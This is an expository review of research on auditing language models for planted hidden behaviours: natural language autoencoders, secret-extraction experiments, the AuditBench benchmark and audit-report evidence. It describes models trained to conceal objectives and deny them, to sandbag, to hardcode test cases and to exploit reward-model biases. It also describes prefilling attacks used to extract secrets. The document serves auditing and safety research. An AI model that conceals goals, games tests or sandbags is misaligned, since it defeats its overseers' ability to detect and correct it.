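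The training objective does not reward true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but reveals little about its argument.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system built by Chalnev. The system's descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the system did, so a description could identify an activation without describing it well.

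Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbaliser was passing information to the reconstructor in a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. As training went on, the descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the activations, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification task where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

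### The hidden-objective game without training data

In the May 2026 test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the flawed version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose this model for the agent because it had no knowledge of the published account of the game. They gave the agent different combinations of tools, including training-data search and the NLA and SAE they had trained on generic text.

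Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports. To win, a report had to show that the target model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the model's grades matched theirs.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data won 12–15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

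These figures look similar to the 13% from 2025, but the conditions were different.

| | July 2025 | May 2026, without training data |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Earlier investigator agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different supporting software |
| Route to the invented documents | Direct search, or an SAE trained on them | None, apart from what the target model had learned |
| Grading | Original instructions | Revised to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals |
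| Success | 13% for single runs, 42% pooled | 12–15% with an NLA, under 3% without |

The two studies therefore cannot show whether NLAs are better than the tools of 2025, but within the 2026 study, the same agent did better with an NLA than without one.

In a typical success, the agent first got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then applied the NLA to the response and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias, mostly at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the habits had in common, and did not help them find many more individual habits.

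Agents that could search all the training data also won more often with an NLA, while the SAE did not reliably help in any condition. But agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later stages of training and looked mainly there. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it almost a distraction. Here, too, the agents' first assumption about where to look could matter more than their tools.

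The NLA's success also depended on the choice of layer, and the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model biases. An auditor who did not already know the answer would have had to guess which layer to use or train NLAs at several layers.

Success on this planted objective may not carry over to other tasks. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no improvement from activation-reading tools when agents predicted how prompt changes would affect behaviour that nobody had planted.

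### Invented details, checks and cost

An auditor can read the original text to catch details that an NLA invents about it. Claims about what the model was planning or believed are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that it grew in other models. They changed the training so that a description must capture the range of activations that could match it, rather than just one. This limited the growth in false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

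Besides reading for themes and repeated claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried checking claims with the reconstructor. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy for an auditor to judge any single claim. All these tests concern claims about the text, so nobody knows how well they apply to claims about the model's reasoning.

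An auditor can test some of those claims by changing the description. For a two-line poem about a carrot, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and replaced related words too. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference. The model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time. The researchers advise auditors to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them with other methods, such as varying the prompt or inspecting the training data.

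NLAs also take a lot of compute. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, took 16 high-end processors a day and a half. Reading an activation then takes about 500 tokens of generated text, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length, so the auditor has to choose which parts to read.

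*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that auditors will often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to work on related versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. If an existing NLA works well enough on the fine-tuned copy, the auditor can reuse it and avoid most of the cost.

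### Extracting a single secret

A secret is narrower than an objective, so researchers can compare many tools on it more easily. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but refuse to reveal it.

The first kind gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The second follows an instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish. The instruction is written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The third answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. The first and third are based on Gemma 2 9B and the second on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

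The auditors were small language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They had not trained the models they audited or built the tools, but they made fewer decisions than Anthropic's agents. Cywiński and colleagues told them what kind of secret to look for, ran the tools, and gave them the output with a single exchange between a user and the audited model. The auditors had one guess for the word or gender and five for the instruction.

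In the first test, users asked ordinary questions, so the replies themselves could contain clues. The figures below for the hidden instruction are average scores out of 100 for how closely the best guess matched the actual instruction, not success rates.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42% | 24 | 52% |
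| With logit lens | 84% | 19 | 68% |
| With the words closest to the activation | 85% | 49 | 56% |
| With SAE feature descriptions | 62% | 20 | 85% |
| With the words closest to SAE features | 85% | 35 | 58% |

No white-box tool was best for all three secrets. SAE descriptions were by far the most useful for gender, which a random guess would get right half the time, but they slightly reduced the score for the hidden instruction. The logit lens doubled the success rate for the secret word but also reduced the score for the instruction. An auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would have had trouble choosing a tool.

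Cywiński and colleagues also applied the tools to the original models, which did not have the secrets, and gave the auditors the output. For the secret word, the auditors' success rate fell from 42% without a tool to 19% with the logit lens and 9% with the words closest to SAE features. The auditors were evidently poor at ignoring irrelevant output, so a tool that produces it can make them less accurate than they would be without a tool.

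In the second test, users asked for the secret directly, and the model often refused. This time Cywiński and colleagues also tried black-box attacks.

| Information given to the auditor | Type of tool | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | None | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| With logit lens | White-box | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| With the words closest to the activation | White-box | 3% | 52 | 58% |
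| With SAE feature descriptions | White-box | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| With noise added to activations | White-box | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| With prefilling | Black-box | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| With user persona sampling | Black-box | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The two best methods were black-box, and prefilling needed only an opening such as "My secret is:". SAE descriptions performed fairly close to the black-box methods when the secret was the user's gender, but every white-box tool did much worse than them on the hidden instruction.

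Every method did badly on the secret word. A model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it in its activations, so a white-box tool may find nothing there. The training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

For the gender secret, the success of prefilling depended on knowing what to write. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on a separate set of questions and kept the best, which succeeded 88% of the time. The average for all ten was 59%, not far above guessing. The choice of opening mattered much less for the hidden instruction, where all ten scored at least 98 out of 100.

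Knowing the secret also helped the researchers apply the white-box tools. When the secret was the user's gender, for example, they read the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question. An auditor who knew only that the model was hiding something would have had less reason to look there.

The training data also affected the results. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations and made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation and repeated the tests, and the published figures come from these revised models.

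Some tools might have worked better with more capable auditors. The small auditors struggled with more than about 50 SAE descriptions at once, so the researchers split the work into several steps for two of the three secrets. Cywiński and colleagues expect that a person or a stronger language model could filter the descriptions easily. Such an auditor might also uncover the secrets just by talking to the models for longer. If so, the tools would add less than it appears from these figures.

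## AuditBench: thirteen tool set-ups on 56 models

Anthropic's hidden-objective game had a single model, so a tool's success there could depend on how Anthropic happened to train that model. AuditBench has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues used it to compare 13 tool set-ups, all used by the same AI agent. The three best set-ups contained no interpretability tool. In each, a second model wrote large batches of prompts for the agent, which then found the hidden behaviour in 52–58% of runs. An agent that could only chat found it in 35.5%.

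### The 56 models

All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one hidden behaviour. Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third writes coded messages about AI welfare into text that seems meant for training other models. A fourth becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, so an auditor who asks only single questions could easily miss the change.

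Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 of ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, much as the model in Anthropic's game was trained on documents about biases in reward models.

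At this stage, the document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%, Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. They collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learned to avoid answers like the original confessions. KTO made the models much less likely to confess. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession give the 56 models.

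The KTO models of March 2026 had an unintended flaw. They often continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unplanned behaviour. About a fifth of the transcripts contained the flaw, nearly all from KTO models. The cause was a mistake in the training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. The success rates below come from the corrected models unless otherwise noted.

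### The agent and its ten guesses

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In every set-up it could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target. Twelve of the 13 set-ups each added one tool. Each run continued until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the tools' output. It then had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched that behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

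The agent had trained neither the models nor the tools, so it was an outsider in the first two senses. Unlike most of the teams in Anthropic's game, it could not search the training data, but the white-box tools required access to the models' activations.

AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and succeed 71% of the time without looking at the model, which is more than any real set-up achieved. AuditBench also has no harmless models, so an agent cannot raise a false alarm about one. The score therefore shows how often an agent's list of up to ten guesses includes the right behaviour. A developer would still have to check each guess, and some of those marked wrong could describe real faults, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

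### Success rates by tool

Three AuditBench tools sample text in an unusual format: prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue without any chat format. Each has a plain version, in which the agent writes every input itself, and a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes a varied batch of inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

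One of the tools was Petri, the automated tester from the saboteur game. It ran about 318 conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

| Set-up | Success rate | Uplift over chat, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | – |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
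| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |
| The other four white-box tools (average) | about 38–39% | about +3 |

The four white-box tools in the last row are activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and a second kind of steering, whose direction comes from comparing replies that begin with a confession-like prefill to replies that begin normally. The figure in the table is derived from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for all five white-box tools on each kind of model. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any kind of model.

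An average can hide large differences between behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 by chat alone. But on the model that withholds information to protect animals, it did so in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 by chat alone. An auditor who combined the two approaches might do better than either agent.

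### Where white-box tools helped

The effect of white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| The model learned its behaviour from | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 either way |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

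Honesty steering did badly everywhere, which lowers all these averages. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools added about 11 points on document-trained models with SFT, which were the easiest models, and about one point or less on average on the other three kinds.

The success of black-box tools also depended on the training method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, but only about 31% on transcript-trained models. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given raw text to continue, so the auditor can find the flaw mostly by reading its description. Most real flaws probably won't have 40,000 training documents describing them.

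The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across the set-ups. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of the four kinds of model is most like a future model with a real hidden flaw, so they advise testing tools on all of them.

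### The model that opposes AI regulation

The strongest result for SAEs comes from a model that expresses scepticism about regulating AI when a user asks about specific legislation. The model learned this behaviour from documents and was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) not to confess it. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

The SAE returned features from 50 general prompts, such as questions about the model's goals, and some of these features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These features led the agent to question the model about AI policy until it was clear that the model was biased against AI regulation in particular. An ordinary conversation would have given the agent no reason to raise the subject.

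There are good reasons not to give this case too much weight. Sheshadri and colleagues chose it to illustrate a tool making a difference. If an SAE had no effect, a gap at least as wide as 1 against 8 would still occur in slightly under 2% of comparisons, and the study contains 280 comparisons, each between one white-box tool and chat on one model. This model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools. Other tools did better on it, with 14 successes out of 16 for activation oracles and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

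In the researchers' other example, by contrast, none of the white-box tools helped the agent find the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained with SFT on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained with SFT on transcripts. When the target model wrote the user's messages, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

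### Why accurate tools did not always help

Before giving the tools to the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tools' output contained useful evidence. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour without investigating further. In another, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the hidden behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

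Agents often did not use a helpful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably revealed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents that did use a tool often called it just five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. Agents also used some tools badly. Prefilling can push a model into saying something it would normally avoid, but agents often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

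Noisy tools did harm by drawing agents away from better lines of enquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with the behaviours in AuditBench. On document-trained models with SFT, where most tools helped, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

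Honesty steering also misled agents by producing false confessions, possibly because of how the researchers obtained the steering direction. They used a pair of conversations in which a parenting adviser has secret instructions to play down serious problems, and a user asks whether it does so. The adviser admits it in one conversation and denies it in the other. The difference between the two could represent a tendency to confess as much as a tendency to be honest. If so, a model steered in this direction would confess even when it had nothing to admit.

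The last cause is that agents drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model hardcodes test cases. When it cannot solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a solution. The SAE showed the agents a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. They asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tested whether the model cheated on impossible problems. The link between such a feature and cheating is obvious only to someone who already knows that the model cheats. In another case, Petri's summaries explicitly described a model whose enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

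### What scaffolding changed

With a scaffolded tool, the agent makes one call and can add a short hint about what to look for. A second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes either 20 or 100 different inputs, and the agent receives all of them along with the target model's replies, each up to 128 tokens long. This addresses the first cause of the gap, because the agent no longer has to call the tool repeatedly or think of good inputs.

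The improvement probably came from having more attempts and more variety among them. The same small model wrote the inputs, so a more capable assistant was not the cause. An agent with plain prefilling uses part of its 25,000 tokens on every attempt, whereas an agent with scaffolded prefilling can get 100 attempts from one call, and their text does not count towards its limit.

No set-up in AuditBench scaffolds ordinary chat. If a second model had written 100 normal questions at a time, the agent might have gained much of the same advantage without prefilling or text completion. The comparison therefore shows that scaffolding these black-box tools helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain comes from the tools rather than from asking many more questions.

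The agent received the output of the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle for the same 50 general prompts, and could not run these tools on a text of its own. An agent that suspected a bias about legislation could not see which features were active on a question about a bill, whereas the auditor of the repair assistant could run the SAE on questions about old washing machines. The AuditBench agent also could not ask the activation oracle its own questions. These tools could therefore reveal only behaviours that left some trace in the activations on general prompts.

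This restriction matters to a debate in the comments on Sheshadri and colleagues' LessWrong post. One commenter had expected white-box tools to have an advantage, because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not to hide anything from those tools. The commenter took the result as significant evidence against this kind of interpretability as a way of auditing models. Another replied that the result was evidence mainly against today's methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what might be possible. The fixed prompts support the second reading to some extent, because even today's methods might do better if the agent could choose what to apply them to.

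### What filtering changed

Raw output from white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use. The SAE tool recorded the 50 most active features for every token in 50 prompts, producing tens of thousands of labels. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features that concerned only grammar or other low-level properties of the text. Haiku then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4. The logit lens tool kept only the positions where the middle layer's predictions differed strongly from the final ones.

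The researchers tuned these settings by trying 11 thresholds for the SAE filter, 15 for the logit lens and nine strengths for steering. They chose the best values using 12 models with known behaviours, because running the full agent for each decision would have cost too much. Thresholds had to be high enough to filter out noise without removing useful evidence. All 12 models had been trained with SFT not to confess. White-box tools did much worse on models trained with KTO, so some of the tuning may not have carried over to those models.

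An outside auditor could reuse published settings but could not tune a tool on the model under investigation, because the right answer is unknown. With activation oracles, an auditor can filter out unreliable answers without knowing the right one. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. When the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its answers were right without the filter and 94.3% with it.

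However, the filter kept answers for only 19.4% of the items. Out of 100 items, an auditor would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with about 47 right and 53 wrong without the filter. The filter is worth using when an auditor has many activations to read and little time to follow false leads, but it would be a poor choice if the flaw showed up in only a few activations.

### Later methods on the same models

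Other researchers have since used AuditBench to test new methods, some of which scored higher than the original tools. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. They first made hundreds of models with known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes, then trained a single adapter to make each one state its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the finished adapter to a new model and ask the model about its behaviour.

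With this adapter, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The baselines differ from those in the revised AuditBench paper, so these three figures are comparable only with each other. The adapter also has a high false-alarm rate, and tends to report one of the behaviours it has learned even when a model has none of them. AuditBench cannot penalise this, because the agent can include false behaviours among its ten guesses without lowering its score.

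Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on the two sandbagging models that the blue team struggled with in Taylor and colleagues' game. 33.0% of its answers described some form of sandbagging, about twice the 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag, but they did not correctly describe what either model was doing. On the open copy of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, an adapter identified 16 of the 52 biases but never mentioned the objective behind them. The agent in the hidden-objective game would still have had to work out what the biases had in common.

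Two methods presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 compare a model with a reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* starts with the difference between the weights of the trained model and those of the original. Any such matrix of differences is a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ give the size of each part, and the vectors *u* and *v* give its direction. The white-box method keeps only the largest part, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. It improved substantially on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. The original tools showed the same pattern.

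The black-box method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word scores, so that words the trained model favours only slightly appear in its output. It matched the white-box method's performance. It also works when a model given a prompt about safety replaces the original model as the reference, so an outside auditor who cannot obtain the original could still use it.

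In October 2026, Prasanna, Tay and Westover described a less direct method in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B, the student, to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, and then questioned the student. They hoped the student would learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. They tested this on the 14 document-trained models with SFT. Under the system prompt that most strongly encouraged disclosure, the original models confessed in 22% of answers on average and the students in 65%.

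The students' figure is the highest rate reached at any point in training, which slightly overstates their performance, but the result held when the researchers chose the point in other ways. They also gave three random answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not told the behaviour and could report that there was none. It identified at least the general topic 78% of the time from the students' answers and 38% from the original models'. The gap shrank when Sonnet could read more answers, so an auditor who reads many answers would gain less from the method.

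Prasanna and colleagues ran one of the few checks for false alarms on this benchmark. They trained a student on a harmless model and looked for confessions to each of the 14 behaviours. The confession rate never exceeded 1.5% for 12 of them. It reached 16.5% for self-promotion and emotional attachment, mostly because a model pressed to name a secret goal tends to make one up. The method was much less effective on models trained with KTO, or when the student was a smaller model with different origins.

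A method from November 2026 tests a suspicion that the auditor already has. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, openly trained a model to show a suspected behaviour but let only a small, randomly chosen fraction *p* of the trainable weights change. They reasoned that a model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it freely. They measured this as

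recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a fraction *p* ÷ behaviour score after training all the weights

They tried the method on AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, keeping only the seven that showed their planted behaviour clearly enough. All seven learned faster than the original Qwen model, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the trainable weights could change. When too few could change, neither the seven models nor the original learned anything, and when too many could, they all learned easily.

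The training examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But an auditor would need to suspect something in this area before writing the examples. The only control for the seven models was the original Qwen, so the test does not show how often a harmless model with other extra training would look suspicious. Kane and colleagues also tested five models of their own against retrained harmless controls, and the method distinguished those models from their controls too.

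### Would a stronger agent close the gap?

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might call tools more often, ignore false leads and think of better hypotheses, which would reduce all three causes of the gap. But it might also find more behaviours through chat alone, leaving less for the tools to add. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 13 set-ups with a stronger agent. Sonnet's success with the students' answers is only a hint, because it read answers chosen for it rather than investigating on its own.

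Stronger agents have used interpretability tools on other models, with mixed results. Kocher and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent the word list from their model comparison, let it question both the trained model and the original, and asked it to work out what the extra training was about. The agent scored higher when the list was better, even when the researchers diluted the training data with up to twice as much unrelated text. But its task was easier than the one in AuditBench, since a list full of words about baking nearly gives away the answer.

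Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent in their prompt-change test, where activation-reading tools brought no improvement. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools' output changed Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better, but about as often it misled Opus or left out what mattered. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. When the change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, an NLA description stated the connection only 0.6% of the time. Opus had to infer the connection from which words appeared close together, and it could already do about as well by reading the transcript.

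## How internal evidence changes an audit report

The people who act on an audit report have usually not used the tools themselves. In the sandbagging game, a referee scored how legible the evidence was. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied the related question of whether the evidence cited in a report supports its claims. A small language model acted as the auditor and wrote 600 reports, and five people reviewed 240 of them. Evidence from inside a model led the auditor to cite much more, but its claims became less closely connected to the text under review. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong case, the auditor cited it almost as often as evidence from the right one.

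### Ten evidence packages

Yoo took 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of laws and other documents on AI governance. The passages included parts of the EU's AI Act and of China's rules on recommendation algorithms. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to explain who must do what under each passage, quote the relevant words, cite entries from a package of evidence, and give its confidence level. It wrote ten reports on each passage, with only the evidence package changing between them.

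The internal evidence came from another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passage. The auditor was an outsider in all three senses, because it had not trained Gemma or built the tools, and neither it nor Yoo worked for Gemma's developer. However, its reports were about the passages rather than flaws in Gemma.

| Package | What the auditor received besides the passage |
|---|---|
| Passage only | Nothing |
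| Surface | Up to five sentences from the passage, chosen because they contained words such as "risk" or "provider", with short notes |
| SAE | Active features, with labels that people had revised where possible, and the words that activated them |
| Raw SAE | Automatically generated labels, without the human revision or the surrounding details |
| Logit lens | The five most favoured words at selected positions in four layers |
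| Steering | How Gemma's next-word predictions changed when Yoo added a direction for duties and risk controls |
| Activation explanations | Short guesses about what the activations meant, which Yoo derived from the SAE labels as a substitute for a real activation oracle |
| Combined white-box | The SAE, logit lens, steering and explanation entries together |
| Hybrid | The surface and combined white-box packages together |
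| Shuffled | A combined white-box package from a different passage |

The shuffled package served as a placebo. It looked the same as the combined package, and Yoo did not tell the auditor that it belonged to another passage. The instructions said to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding, so an auditor that checked for relevance should have cited very little of it.

### More citations, weaker grounding

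Reports averaged 3.87 citations with the surface package, 10.13 with the combined white-box package, and 9.65 with the shuffled package. A large number of citations therefore does not show that the evidence is relevant.

The human reviewers first wrote their own answers from the passages, without seeing any reports. They then scored the reports for four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5. Correctness measured how well a report matched the reviewers' answer, and grounding measured whether its main claims rested on specific words in the passage. Misuse covered reading too much into internal evidence, citing too much of it, or relying on irrelevant entries.

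| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined white-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the combined package, the auditor still usually understood the rule, because it could read the passage. But grounding was worse than with the surface package for 53 of the 60 passages. One passage contained two Chinese rules: officials who inspect recommendation algorithms must keep what they learn confidential, and anyone may report a violation. The report written with the combined package concentrated on confidentiality, while the one written with the hybrid package covered both rules.

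The hybrid package scored highest for usefulness. Its score was higher than the surface package's on 17 passages, lower on three and the same on 40. The average gain was only about a quarter of a point, and on the 20 passages that Yoo used to compare two reviewers, they gave the same usefulness score just 53% of the time.

The hybrid package was also much larger, with about 23 entries compared with three in the surface package. Yoo therefore cannot tell whether the benefit came from keeping sentences from the passage next to the internal evidence or from having more material. Across the reviewed reports, larger packages were associated with more misuse (correlation 0.46) but not with more usefulness (−0.03). Yoo suggests testing a hybrid package with a limit on its size.

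The design largely explains the lowest and highest misuse scores. Every surface report scored 1 because it had no internal evidence to misuse, and every shuffled report scored 5 because none of its internal evidence was relevant. The scores of 2.50 and 2.13 are more informative because those auditors had evidence from the right passage and still misused some of it.

Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored 4 out of 5 for correctness while citing evidence from the wrong case. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. One report summarized an EU rule on technical documentation mostly accurately but supported the summary with logit lens output from another passage. A reviewer who compared only its conclusions with the law might well have accepted it. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make this mistake.

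In a search for a hidden objective, a reviewer has no passage to check the conclusion against, so irrelevant evidence could do more harm. But internal evidence might also be more useful there, because the report is about the model itself. Yoo's scores cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Why the auditor preferred labels

The auditor cited 93.2% of the SAE entries in the combined packages, compared with 33.9% of the logit lens entries, 3.1% of the steering entries and 2.8% of the activation explanations. It cited the logit lens more often, 232 times against 68 for SAEs. Judging by these figures, each package held only one or two SAE entries and about 11 logit lens entries, which made it easier to cite nearly all the SAE entries. But the auditor also cited 95.9% of the SAE entries in the shuffled packages, so relevance evidently had little effect on whether it cited them.

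SAE labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" are words that policy reports already use, so the auditor could put them into a finding without further work. A steering entry listed changes in predicted words and a measure of how much the probabilities had changed, and the auditor would have had to work out what these meant for the passage.

But readability cannot be the whole explanation, because the activation explanations were also in plain English. Those explanations carried a notice that they were only a substitute, and they repeated information that the auditor could cite from SAE entries instead. Yoo proposes hiding the labels and showing only numbers, which would reveal how much the labels encourage misuse.

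The quality of the labels may also matter. In a smaller review of 20 passages, reports scored 3.15 for grounding with the SAE package and 1.25 with the raw one. The raw package lacked both the human revision and the surrounding details, so either could explain the difference.

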